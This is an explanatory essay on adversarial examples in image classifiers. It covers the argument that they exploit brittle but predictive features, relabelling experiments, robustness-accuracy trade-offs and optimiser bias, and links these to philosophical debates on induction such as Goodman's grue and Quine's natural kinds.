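# Robustness as a human prior that training data alone cannot supply

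## What does it mean to say that adversarial examples exploit real features?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the model changes its answer. The best-known examples are images. *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a blog post by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), traces work on such attacks back to at least 2004, and wide interest in them to 2013, when researchers found that neural networks were also vulnerable. For some years, researchers usually blamed flaws in the models that more data or better training methods would remove. In 2019 the MIT group proposed instead that the tiny changes alter patterns that people don't see but that really do help to predict the right answer. If so, training a model only to get the answers right does nothing to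 make it favour the patterns people use, and that preference has to come from outside the data.

### Classifiers and the changes that fool them

An image classifier takes a picture, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "pig". What it returns depends on a large number of adjustable settings, the parameters. Standard training adjusts them to make the model's average error on a collection of labelled pictures as small as possible. Writing x for a picture, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters and "loss" for the measure of error, the goal is to

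minimise, over θ, the average of loss(x, y; θ).

The procedure uses no other information, so it has no description of what a pig is or which parts of a picture a person would look at.

The blog post's example is a photograph of a pig, which a neural network called Inception-v3 labels correctly. Every pixel has a value between 0 and 1. Change each one by at most 0.005, in the right direction, and the picture looks the same as before, but the network now returns "airliner" with high confidence. The direction matters a great deal, since random changes of similar size do far less damage. To find a damaging one, an attacker turns the training problem round: the parameters stay fixed, and the search is for a small change δ to the picture that makes the error as large as possible,

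maximise, over δ in Δ, loss(x + δ, y; θ).

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "airliner", instead searches for the change that minimizes the loss for that answer.

The symbol Δ stands for the perturbation set, the changes that a designer decides should not alter the answer. For the pig, it contains every change that moves no pixel by more than 0.005. Another common choice is to limit the distance between the old picture and the new one (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

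Models that classify ordinary pictures very well can fail completely on pictures changed within that limit. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the central paper on this subject, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as dog, frog and ship. The network classified 95.25% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still got right under the worst change the attack could find, was 4.49% when the total distance could be at most 0.25, and zero at 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is small enough that, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 colour values, it changes each by less than 0.01.

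### Predictive, robust and brittle features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any function f that turns an input into a number. This includes a measure of how furry an image looks, but also a weighted sum of scattered pixels with no name. They work with two classes, labeled y = +1 or −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

A feature is predictive ("useful" in the paper) if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

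E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E is the average over the data distribution, the whole population of labelled pictures from which the training and test sets come. A predictive feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The minimum inside the brackets selects, for each picture separately, the change that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong label. (The paper uses an infimum, which is equivalent here.) A brittle feature, which the paper calls "non-robust", is predictive but fails this second condition because changes within Δ can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

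Two features can predict labels equally well on unaltered data even though only one of them is robust. Suppose one measurement of a picture equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can shift any measurement by up to 0.1. The attacker can lower y · f(x) only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this example. Now add a second measurement that equals 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Scaling it to variance one multiplies it by 20, so this feature also equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and predicts the label perfectly. But the same shift of 0.1 in the measurement now changes the feature by 2, which can lower a cat's score from 1 to −1.

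Standard training does not distinguish robust features from brittle ones either, at least in the simplified model that the paper analyses. In that model, the classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum of its features, and the loss falls as the sum agrees better with the label. Each feature's contribution depends only on E[y · f(x)], its average agreement with the label, and not on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. The narrow claim, then, is that standard training on labelled examples gives no reason to prefer a robust feature to an equally predictive brittle one.

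### Useless directions or useful patterns

The argument so far rests only on definitions and algebra, so it would hold even if real pictures contained no brittle features worth learning. In 2019, the open question was whether they do, and "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" framed it as a choice between two explanations.

One explanation is that adversarial examples come from bugs, meaning that a network is oversensitive to something that has no bearing on the classes. Engstrom and colleagues describe a classifier that puts a large weight on a measurement that is useless on natural images. An attacker makes that measurement slightly positive or slightly negative, and the large weight turns this small change into a wrong classification. Overfitting to a limited training set could produce such a weight, and other researchers had pointed to the number of dimensions in an image.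 Mądry, who coauthored the paper, says in his lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* that this view rests on the belief that "better" models would not have the sensitivity.

The rival explanation is that the network relies on a pattern that helps it classify new, untouched pictures, and the attacker flips that pattern. On this view, a change that turns "dog" into "cat" adds something that goes with cats in natural pictures, though no person would notice it. Training a more accurate model doesn't fix the problem, because dropping the pattern would lower its accuracy.

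These explanations lead to different predictions about a new model trained only on the changes. It should be able to recognise real cats if the changes consist of predictive features, but would learn nothing about real cats if the changes consist of useless directions.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues ran that test. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. For each training picture, they then picked a wrong class as the target and searched, in 100 small steps, for a change within the distance limit that made the classifier return the target. They stored the altered picture under the target's label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like the old one with wrong labels. They then trained a new classifier on it in the standard way and tested it on the original test pictures, unaltered and correctly labeled.

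They used two methods to choose the wrong class for each picture. With random targets, a dog picture could get any label, so what people see in it has almost nothing to do with its label. With fixed targets, each class takes the label of the next one on the list, so every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set is labeled "frog". This is a much harsher test, because a model that learned only from what people see would fit the training labels perfectly and then call every test dog a frog.

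The experiment used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The distance limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
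| Altered pictures, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, but a model trained without any correctly labelled pictures scored more than 40%. That is hard to explain if the changes are meaningless. The ImageNet column is harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the nine groups. If the test pictures follow those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A model seems unlikely to learn that habit from the fixed-target data, where every dog has some other label, but the CIFAR-10 figures are still clearer evidence.

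Other researchers have replicated the result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two outside researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the experiment independently, though both were initially sceptical. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The fixed-target figure is ten points below the original but still far above chance.

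How strongly the new models rely on brittle features is less settled than whether they use them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, also counted how often his fixed-target model gave the shifted label that the visible picture would suggest, such as "frog" for a dog. With a limit on total distance five times as large as the original, the model gave the correct label for 33.2% of test pictures and the shifted label for 27.3%. With a limit on each pixel instead, the order reversed, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted. His models had therefore learned from both brittle and visible features, and which had more influence depended on the type of attack. Engstrom and colleagues report that brittle features had more influence in their own runs. It is safe to conclude that brittle features are enough for fairly good classification and that networks learn them even when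 visible features compete with them, but not that networks prefer brittle features in general.

Reliance on real patterns would also explain the older puzzle of why adversarial examples made for one network often fool a separately trained network, even one of a different design. Two networks that learn from the same kind of data could easily find the same predictive patterns, whereas accidental flaws would have to coincide. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures they had made with their ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on the real test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

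None of this rules out bugs. Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that each explanation is true of some examples, but they argue that repairing the bugs would leave the features in place.

### The planet Erm

A companion blog post on the researchers' site, Gradient Science, with the same title as the paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also presents the argument as a story. The Nets live on the distant planet Erm and are blind except when they look at the pictures in a secret collection called See-Far. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and mean nothing to them. A Net's social rank depends on sorting the pictures into ten arbitrary categories, so the Nets become expert at finding patterns that help, and they name the best ones. A TOOGIT, for instance, is a strong sign of a "1".

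Some Nets get hold of a machine-learning paper written by humans. A figure shows a "2", then a GAB, which every Net knows as a sign of a "4", and then the sum of the two, which to a Net is plainly a "4". According to the paper, the first and last pictures belong in the same category. The Nets are baffled, and wonder what other useful patterns humans have missed.

The names are puns on neural networks (the Nets), CIFAR (See-Far) and ERM, the standard abbreviation for empirical risk minimisation, which is the technical name for standard training. The story makes it easier to see that the phrase "meaningless perturbation" relies on human background knowledge. People interpret a picture of a dog using a lifetime's experience of dogs, light, fur and solid objects, while the Nets have only the pictures, the categories and a reward for accuracy. Mądry gets the same effect in *Adversarial Robustness*,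 another of his lectures, by renaming the classes "tap" and "toc". Without the words "dog" and "cat", it is no longer obvious why one predictive pattern should count as real and another as a trick.

### The call for human priors

Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". The features exist in the data and predict the labels, but they are brittle relative to a perturbation set that people chose to match what people can see. They conclude that models that are both robust and interpretable will need "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". A prior is a preference among hypotheses that a learner has before training, or that somebody imposes on it independently of the data. The prior needed here is an invariance, which means that a given kind of change to the input leaves the answer the same. According to the blog post, it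 can be built into a network's architecture or its training, for example through adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst change to each example within the perturbation set.

Interpretability methods often explain a model's decision after training, for instance by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. If the model relies on brittle features, a faithful explanation has to include them, and people won't understand it. An explanation that leaves them out will look sensible but misdescribe the model. On this argument, no method applied after training can produce an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, so the intervention has to come earlier.

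The paper's experiments support only a narrow claim about standard training on labelled examples. Its conclusion could be read more broadly, as saying that no training data of any kind can give a model a preference for robust features unless people have put that preference into the data. The relabelling experiment does not test this broader claim, because every model in it learned from pictures paired with class labels, whether the labels were right or wrong.

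## Does a labelled dataset contain anything that favours the features people use?

A labelled dataset favours the features people use only where those features also do the most to predict the labels, and even then standard training may mix brittle features in. The reasoning is short enough to write out as premises:

1. Standard training chooses a classifier by its average loss on labelled examples, and the perturbation set Δ does not appear in that average.
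2. A feature counts as robust or brittle only relative to Δ.
3. Real image collections contain brittle features that predict the label well.
4. People choose Δ to match what people cannot see, and nothing in the pictures or their class labels marks it out.

Standard training on labelled examples gives no reason to prefer a robust feature to an equally predictive brittle one, so anyone who wants that preference has to add it.

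This conclusion is the narrow claim, and it follows from premises 1 and 2, which follow from the definitions. Premise 3 rests on evidence, mainly the relabelling experiment. Without premise 3, the narrow claim would be true but would not matter in practice. Premise 4 explains why the missing preference is a human one.

The broad claim is that no training data can supply the preference unless people have put it there. This needs the further premise that no kind of data, including video, text and finer labels, contains any information about Δ except what people added. The loss formula can't support that premise, because it takes the data as given.

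Training can produce a robust classifier, and sometimes does, for reasons unrelated to the labels. This is consistent with the narrow claim, which is only that the labelled dataset gives no reason to prefer such a classifier.

### What the loss formula rewards

Write w for a feature's weight in the simplified classifier of Ilyas and colleagues, and ρ for its average agreement with the label, E[y · f(x)]. If the two classes are equally common, the average loss is

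−(w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + w₃ρ₃ + …).

Larger weights always lower this loss, so something has to limit their overall size. If their squares must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's ρ, so better predictors get larger weights. Two features with the same ρ get the same weight, even if one is the outline of an animal and the other is a faint pattern that an attacker can reverse.

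Adversarial training minimises a different quantity,

E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

so a feature now counts only for the agreement that is left after the worst change. Δ has entered the calculation, and somebody had to choose it.

Ilyas and colleagues chose their loss for simplicity and note that the model extends to others, such as the logistic loss, which is common in practice. Premise 1 holds whatever the loss, since an average over unaltered examples contains no Δ. But the rule that every predictive feature gets a weight proportional to its own ρ depends on the simplified loss. Under the logistic loss, an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the average, so a feature's value depends on how well the other features already classify the examples.

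### When brittle features add accuracy

Sometimes the labels favour brittle features, because a classifier that ignores them makes more mistakes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this in a simple case. Each input has one strong measurement and a large number d of weak ones. The strong measurement is +1 or −1 and matches the label y with probability p, say 95%. Each weak measurement is noise of variance 1 around a mean of ηy, where η is tiny.

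With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak measurement has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the mean is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every measurement by up to 2η, here 0.06, the strong measurement hardly changes, but the attacker can move the centre of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03, or from −0.03 to 0.03, so that they match the other class. Their mean then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

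The theorem covers every possible classifier, however anyone trains it. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is at most r, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

r · p / (1 − p).

With p = 95%, the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. The bound is tight, since a classifier that uses only the strong measurement has standard and robust accuracies of 95%.

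To see why, suppose the two classes are cats and dogs, and take a cat whose strong measurement is correct. After the attack, it has the strong measurement of a cat and the weak measurements of a dog. A natural dog whose strong measurement is wrong looks the same. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so the more attacked cats it gets right, the more of those dogs it gets wrong. The strong measurement is correct for 95% of cats and wrong for only 5% of dogs, so each percentage point of error on natural inputs allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

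The theorem concerns the whole distribution, not a sample from it, so more examples of the same kind don't help. Even the classifier with the fewest possible errors is brittle. Maximising accuracy must reduce robustness when the robust features leave errors that only brittle features can correct, which here means whenever p is below 1. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training objective matters. In a slightly modified version of this setting, a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, reaches over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy when it minimises its usual loss, but scores p on both when it minimises the adversarial loss.

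Later theory reaches similar conclusions. In the models that *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyses, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would disappear without them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses an example much like Tsipras and colleagues' to argue that weak features are useful and may be what makes a standard classifier excellent.

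Real pictures need not resemble this construction. Researchers commonly assume that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on ordinary image collections, with people as the obvious example, and real image classes do appear to be well separated. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 90.83% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.25% for the standard network. Its robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5 was 70.90%, compared with zero for the standard network. The 4.4-point drop on unaltered pictures fits the idea that the standard network was getting useful information from brittle features, but it doesn't prove it, because adversarial training may also need more data to work well. Tsipras and colleagues found evidence against that second explanation. In their experiments, adversarial training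 could improve accuracy when training pictures were few, especially on handwritten digits, and the robust models fell behind as the training set grew.

To see which pictures make up the difference, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained (robust) one on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image classifiers. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the standard network was right on 10.0%, and only the robust one on 4.3%. On this evidence, brittle features help on balance but also mislead the standard network on some unaltered photographs.

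To check that fine detail was responsible, Zhang and colleagues filtered it out. On the photographs that only the standard network had got right, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%. On those that only the robust network had got right, a milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%. Any disturbance would cause some of this change, since accuracy can only fall from 100% or rise from zero. Two separately trained networks will also disagree on some photographs by chance, so the standard network's net advantage of 5.7 points is a more reliable finding than the exact size of either group.

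### Two Gaussian clouds

The shape of the data affects how strongly the labels push a classifier to use brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. In the simplest case, the measurements vary independently within each class, so Σ is just a list of variances. The best standard classifier then weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance.

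This amounts to measuring distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction, which statisticians call Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's limit is on ordinary distance, so in a direction where the clouds are very narrow, a step that is short by the attacker's measure is long by the classifier's. If the class centres also differ in that direction, the classifier has a predictive feature that a small change can reverse.

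Their first theorem puts a number on this mismatch. The attacker may make any change but pays a penalty for its size, at a rate C. Writing s for the variance in one direction, the extra loss that the attacker can inflict on the standard model is the sum, over all directions, of

(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1.

A direction whose variance is barely above 1/C adds a very large amount to the sum. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the two ways of measuring distance then agree up to a constant. The loss here measures how badly the model fits the clouds rather than how many inputs it misclassifies, but the two are closely related in this setting.

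A second theorem describes what robust training does. It learns the true class centres but replaces each variance s with a larger one,

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. A direction with almost no variance gets a learned variance of about 1/λ, while one with a large variance gains only about 2/λ. Robust training thus blends the data's metric with the attacker's. Since each weight is a mean divided by a variance, it also puts a ceiling on the weight that a narrow direction can have.

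Suppose two measurements have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The class centres are five times further apart on the first measurement, but the second is the better predictor because it is much less noisy. The standard weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. For an input of the positive class, the weighted sum averages 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. It falls on the correct side of zero 98.7% of the time.

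The weight vector has length √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02, so an attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.4 can lower the sum by 0.4 × 20.02 ≈ 8.0. The average then drops from 5 to −3.0, and accuracy falls to 8.9%.

With robust training at an illustrative 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, so the weights are about 0.84 and 1.46. The sum now averages 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.85, and the attacker can reduce it by only 0.67.

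| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy after the worst change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 8.9% |
| Robust, 1/λ = 0.1 | 0.84 and 1.46 | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| First measurement only | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Second measurement only | 0 and 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Robust training lowers accuracy by about 8 points and raises robust accuracy by over 60. The robustly trained model still makes some use of the second measurement, so it does better on unaltered inputs than a model that uses only the first. It does slightly worse than that model under attack because λ here isn't tuned to a distance of 0.4, and because the theorem concerns how well the model fits the clouds, not its error rate. The formula is also exact only for a slightly different problem, in which the attacker applies a single linear rule to all inputs and the limit is on the average squared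 size of the changes. The two problems become the same as the number of measurements grows.

After robust training, the weight vector also points in a more intuitive direction. Its angle to the line joining the two class centres falls from about 76 degrees to about 49. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for the worst case over all possible centres. They suggest thinking of robust training as a prior on the features, whose weight relative to the data depends on the attacker's strength.

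### When several classifiers are equally accurate

In other datasets the labels favour neither kind of feature. In the cats and dogs example, suppose the first measurement is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A classifier that gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of w labels every animal correctly whether w is 0, 1 or 100. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1, a cat's weighted total can fall to 0.9 − 0.05w, so the attack fails if w is below 18 and succeeds if w is above it. Accuracy on unaltered data is therefore the same for w = 1, which withstands the attack, and w = 20, which does not.

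The training procedure determines w. The usual procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero on these data, it arrives at weights in the ratio 1 to 0.05, which are very robust. But if an engineer first rescales both measurements to variance one, a routine step, the two become identical and gradient descent weights them equally. In the original units, this is a weight of 20 on the second measurement. Accuracy is still 100%, but robust accuracy is now zero, even though the animals and labels have not changed.

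Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that the trained classifier depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Their result covers linear classifiers trained indefinitely, with a suitable loss, on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. Each optimiser they consider then ends at the classifier that tolerates the largest change to the training examples, but the measure of size differs between optimisers. For gradient descent, it is ordinary distance. For coordinate descent, which changes only the most influential weight at each step, it is the largest change to any one measurement. For sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, it is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

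The unscaled cat and dog measurements give a small example. The table lists the size that a change must exceed to fool each classifier.

| Optimiser | Weights reached (ratio) | Limit on each measurement | Limit on ordinary distance | Limit on the sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 1 : 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gradient descent | 1 : 0.05 | 0.955 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Sign gradient descent | 1 : 1 | 0.525 | 0.742 | 1.050 |

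If a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly and the attacker's limit is on ordinary distance, gradient descent on the logistic loss will eventually find the most robust straight boundary for the training examples, without any adversarial training. This means that a claim by Ilyas and colleagues is too strong as a general rule. To argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy, they describe two classes that many different boundaries separate perfectly. They write that any standard loss will produce an accurate but brittle classifier, and that only robust training will find the boundary that is both accurate and robust, by making the classifier ignore a brittle feature that predicts well. Their claim can still hold for other attackers, other optimisers or training that stops early.

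Researchers use the term implicit bias for this tendency towards some solutions among many that fit equally well. It is a prior, because it does not come from the data. The narrow claim holds, since the labels give no reason to choose the robust classifier. But standard training still favours some solutions, so an engineer who picks an optimiser, a network design or a unit of measurement also picks a prior, usually without meaning to.

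The same thing happens in real networks. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023), Ma, Pan and Farahmand trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and with Adam and RMSProp, which also adjust the step size separately for each parameter. On each dataset the three optimisers gave similar accuracy, but the networks trained with stochastic gradient descent were always the most robust, both to random noise and to two kinds of attack. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already proved a similar gap for a constructed learning problem.

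Ma and colleagues trace part of the difference to fine patterns in the pictures that can be removed with almost no effect on accuracy. They call a network's use of these patterns "under-constrained" because the training objective depends only on getting the relevant information right. The patterns are closer to the useless directions of the "bugs" explanation than to brittle features. So the labels can leave open both which of several good predictors a network uses and how it responds to details that predict nothing.

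An implicit bias can also work against robustness. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The data fall into well-separated clusters whose centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Some of these networks classify the data correctly and change their answer only if the input moves a distance comparable to the gap between clusters. The paper proves that gradient descent with very small steps instead reaches a network that classifies new examples well but can be fooled by a much smaller change, and the same change works on different examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar bias but measured robustness only on the training examples.

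*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains how this comes about. Gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weights an average of several cluster centres, rather than devoting separate units to separate clusters. A change in the direction opposite to that average therefore weakens the evidence from all of those clusters at once. Two remedies work, at least in theory. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that on data of this kind, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads training to a robust network. *Feature Averaging* keeps the ReLU but labels each example with its cluster, not just its class, and a network of the same type can then reach the best possible robustness.

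A network trained on finer labels becomes robust, even though the labels contain no perturbation set and nobody tells the network which changes to ignore. So training data can supply the preference without describing it. Whether this counts against the broad claim depends on where the finer labels come from. If people write them, they have still added something to the data, though they may not have been thinking about robustness.

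### When the robust feature predicts better

Even when the robust feature is the best predictor, the labels may not be enough to make a classifier rely on it. Suppose a robust feature matches the label every time, while three independent brittle features each match it 90% of the time. A sensible person would use the robust feature and ignore the others. Under the simplified loss, however, the robust feature has ρ = 1 and each brittle one has ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.8 : 0.8. Together the brittle features outweigh the robust one by 2.4 to 1. The classifier is therefore wrong in the one case in a thousand where all three brittle features are wrong, so adding them lowers its accuracy from 100% to 99.9%. If an attacker can reverse all three, its robust accuracy is zero.

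The outcome in this case depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, gradient descent eventually stops using the brittle features entirely, provided that the training set includes some of the rare examples where all three are wrong. Faghri and colleagues use the result that training moves toward the classifier with the widest margin on its worst example, which here uses only the robust feature. The simplified model therefore overstates how easily training leads to reliance on inferior brittle features, at least for linear classifiers.

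Networks with hidden layers can favour a feature because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets with two features and separately controlled how reliably each predicted the label and how available it was, meaning how easily a model could extract it. They varied availability mainly by making a feature larger in the input. They then compared how much a trained model relied on the more available feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. Linear models were close to the best classifier, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create a bias towards the more available feature, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the feature that predicted the label less reliably.

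The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape encoded one of the features. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour predicted the label better. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that very wide two-layer ReLU networks have this kind of bias and linear ones do not. Linear and nonlinear models trained on the same data behaved differently, so the preference must come from the model and not from the labels.

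This preference need not favour brittle features. In these experiments the more available feature was the larger one in the input, and larger features are generally harder to reverse with a small change. Preferring large features could therefore make a network more robust to tiny attacks while still leading it to rely on different features from the ones people use. For example, ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape, so a network may misclassify a hairless cat whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's.

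## Is this more than the general point that all learning needs assumptions?

Part of this is just the general point. David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that past observations don't logically settle what comes next, and computer scientists have since proved theorems to much the same effect. If every learner needs some assumption that its data cannot supply, then a classifier needs one before it will prefer robust features to brittle ones. But adversarial examples also show that the assumptions neural networks actually have, though good enough to classify new photographs, differ from people's, and researchers can measure by how much.

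### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's version of the old problem, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, comes closest to brittle features. Let t be a future date, say 1 January 2050. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. For example, a stone that has always been blue and first comes out of the ground in 2051 is grue.

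Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, since it is green and was examined before 2050. The same stones therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and another thousand green emeralds tomorrow would add a thousand instances to each. But for an emerald first dug up in 2051, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. As Hatef (2024) stresses in *Projectibility and Science*, these predictions are incompatible, so anyone who wants to make a prediction has to commit to one of the two words.

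Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, while "green" needs no date. But suppose we call an object "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise", and in that language "green" is the term that needs a date. Rudolf Carnap proposed to separate primitive properties, such as green, from complex ones, such as grue, but which properties count as primitive also depends on the starting language. Logical form doesn't help either, because the two hypotheses have the same form.

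Goodman based his own solution on habit. People have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is entrenched in the language, and a proper induction is one that uses well-entrenched words. This gives the expected answer about emeralds, but it means that whether an induction is proper depends on the history of a language. As Hatef notes, that makes it harder to see why inductive knowledge should be reliable. The Nets of the planet Erm, who have used TOOGITs and GABs successfully for generations, would be as justified in using their words for induction as people are in using "furry".

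### An evolved sense of similarity

W. V. Quine thought the preference was less arbitrary than that. In his essay "Natural Kinds", he argued that people expect the next emerald to be green because green things look alike to them, and that this sense of similarity is older than any language and shared by animals. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he reasoned that if our sense of similarity fits nature well enough to make simple predictions succeed, it is presumably a product of natural selection. An animal that grouped berries by how high they hung, rather than by the colour that marks the poisonous ones, would have left fewer descendants.

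This explains well where the human preference comes from, but justifies it less well. All of that selection happened before t, when an ancestor who expected things to be grue would have eaten the same berries as one who expected them to be green.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes a similar point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. If the first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection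 produces creatures that can handle new numbers only if the starting population was already biased towards rules like "return the number". Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution did start with such a bias, because randomly arranged molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

Quine also argued that our inherited standards of similarity change with experience, and that scientific theory eventually supplies new ones, which lead away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity". For example, a whale looks like a fish, but zoologists class it with the cow. Hatef discusses a circularity in this account. Science is itself inductive, so it seems to need the sorting of good predicates from bad that it is supposed to provide. He tries to avoid the circularity by relying on philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real, which works only if those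 arguments don't also depend on induction.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner applied both halves of Quine's view to adversarial examples in 2020. An adversarial change, by definition, alters a network's answer but not a person's, so the brittle features it exploits lie outside people's evolved sense of similarity and are not natural in Quine's terms. They may still be good guides to the world, since Quine expected mature science to stop relying on natural features. According to Buckner, networks start from a wider range of features than evolution made available to people. He gives protein folding as a speculative example. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins better than the models that scientists had built by hand, perhaps by using patterns that span the whole chain of amino acids and that nobody can grasp. However, explanations based on such patterns may never give anyone a feeling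 of understanding, and some of the patterns may be artefacts of how networks process their inputs.

If Buckner is right, the case for human features cannot rest on prediction alone. Goodman asked which word would give true predictions about new emeralds. When a brittle feature also gives true predictions about new pictures, we need another reason to avoid it, such as protecting against attackers or wanting to understand what a model is doing.

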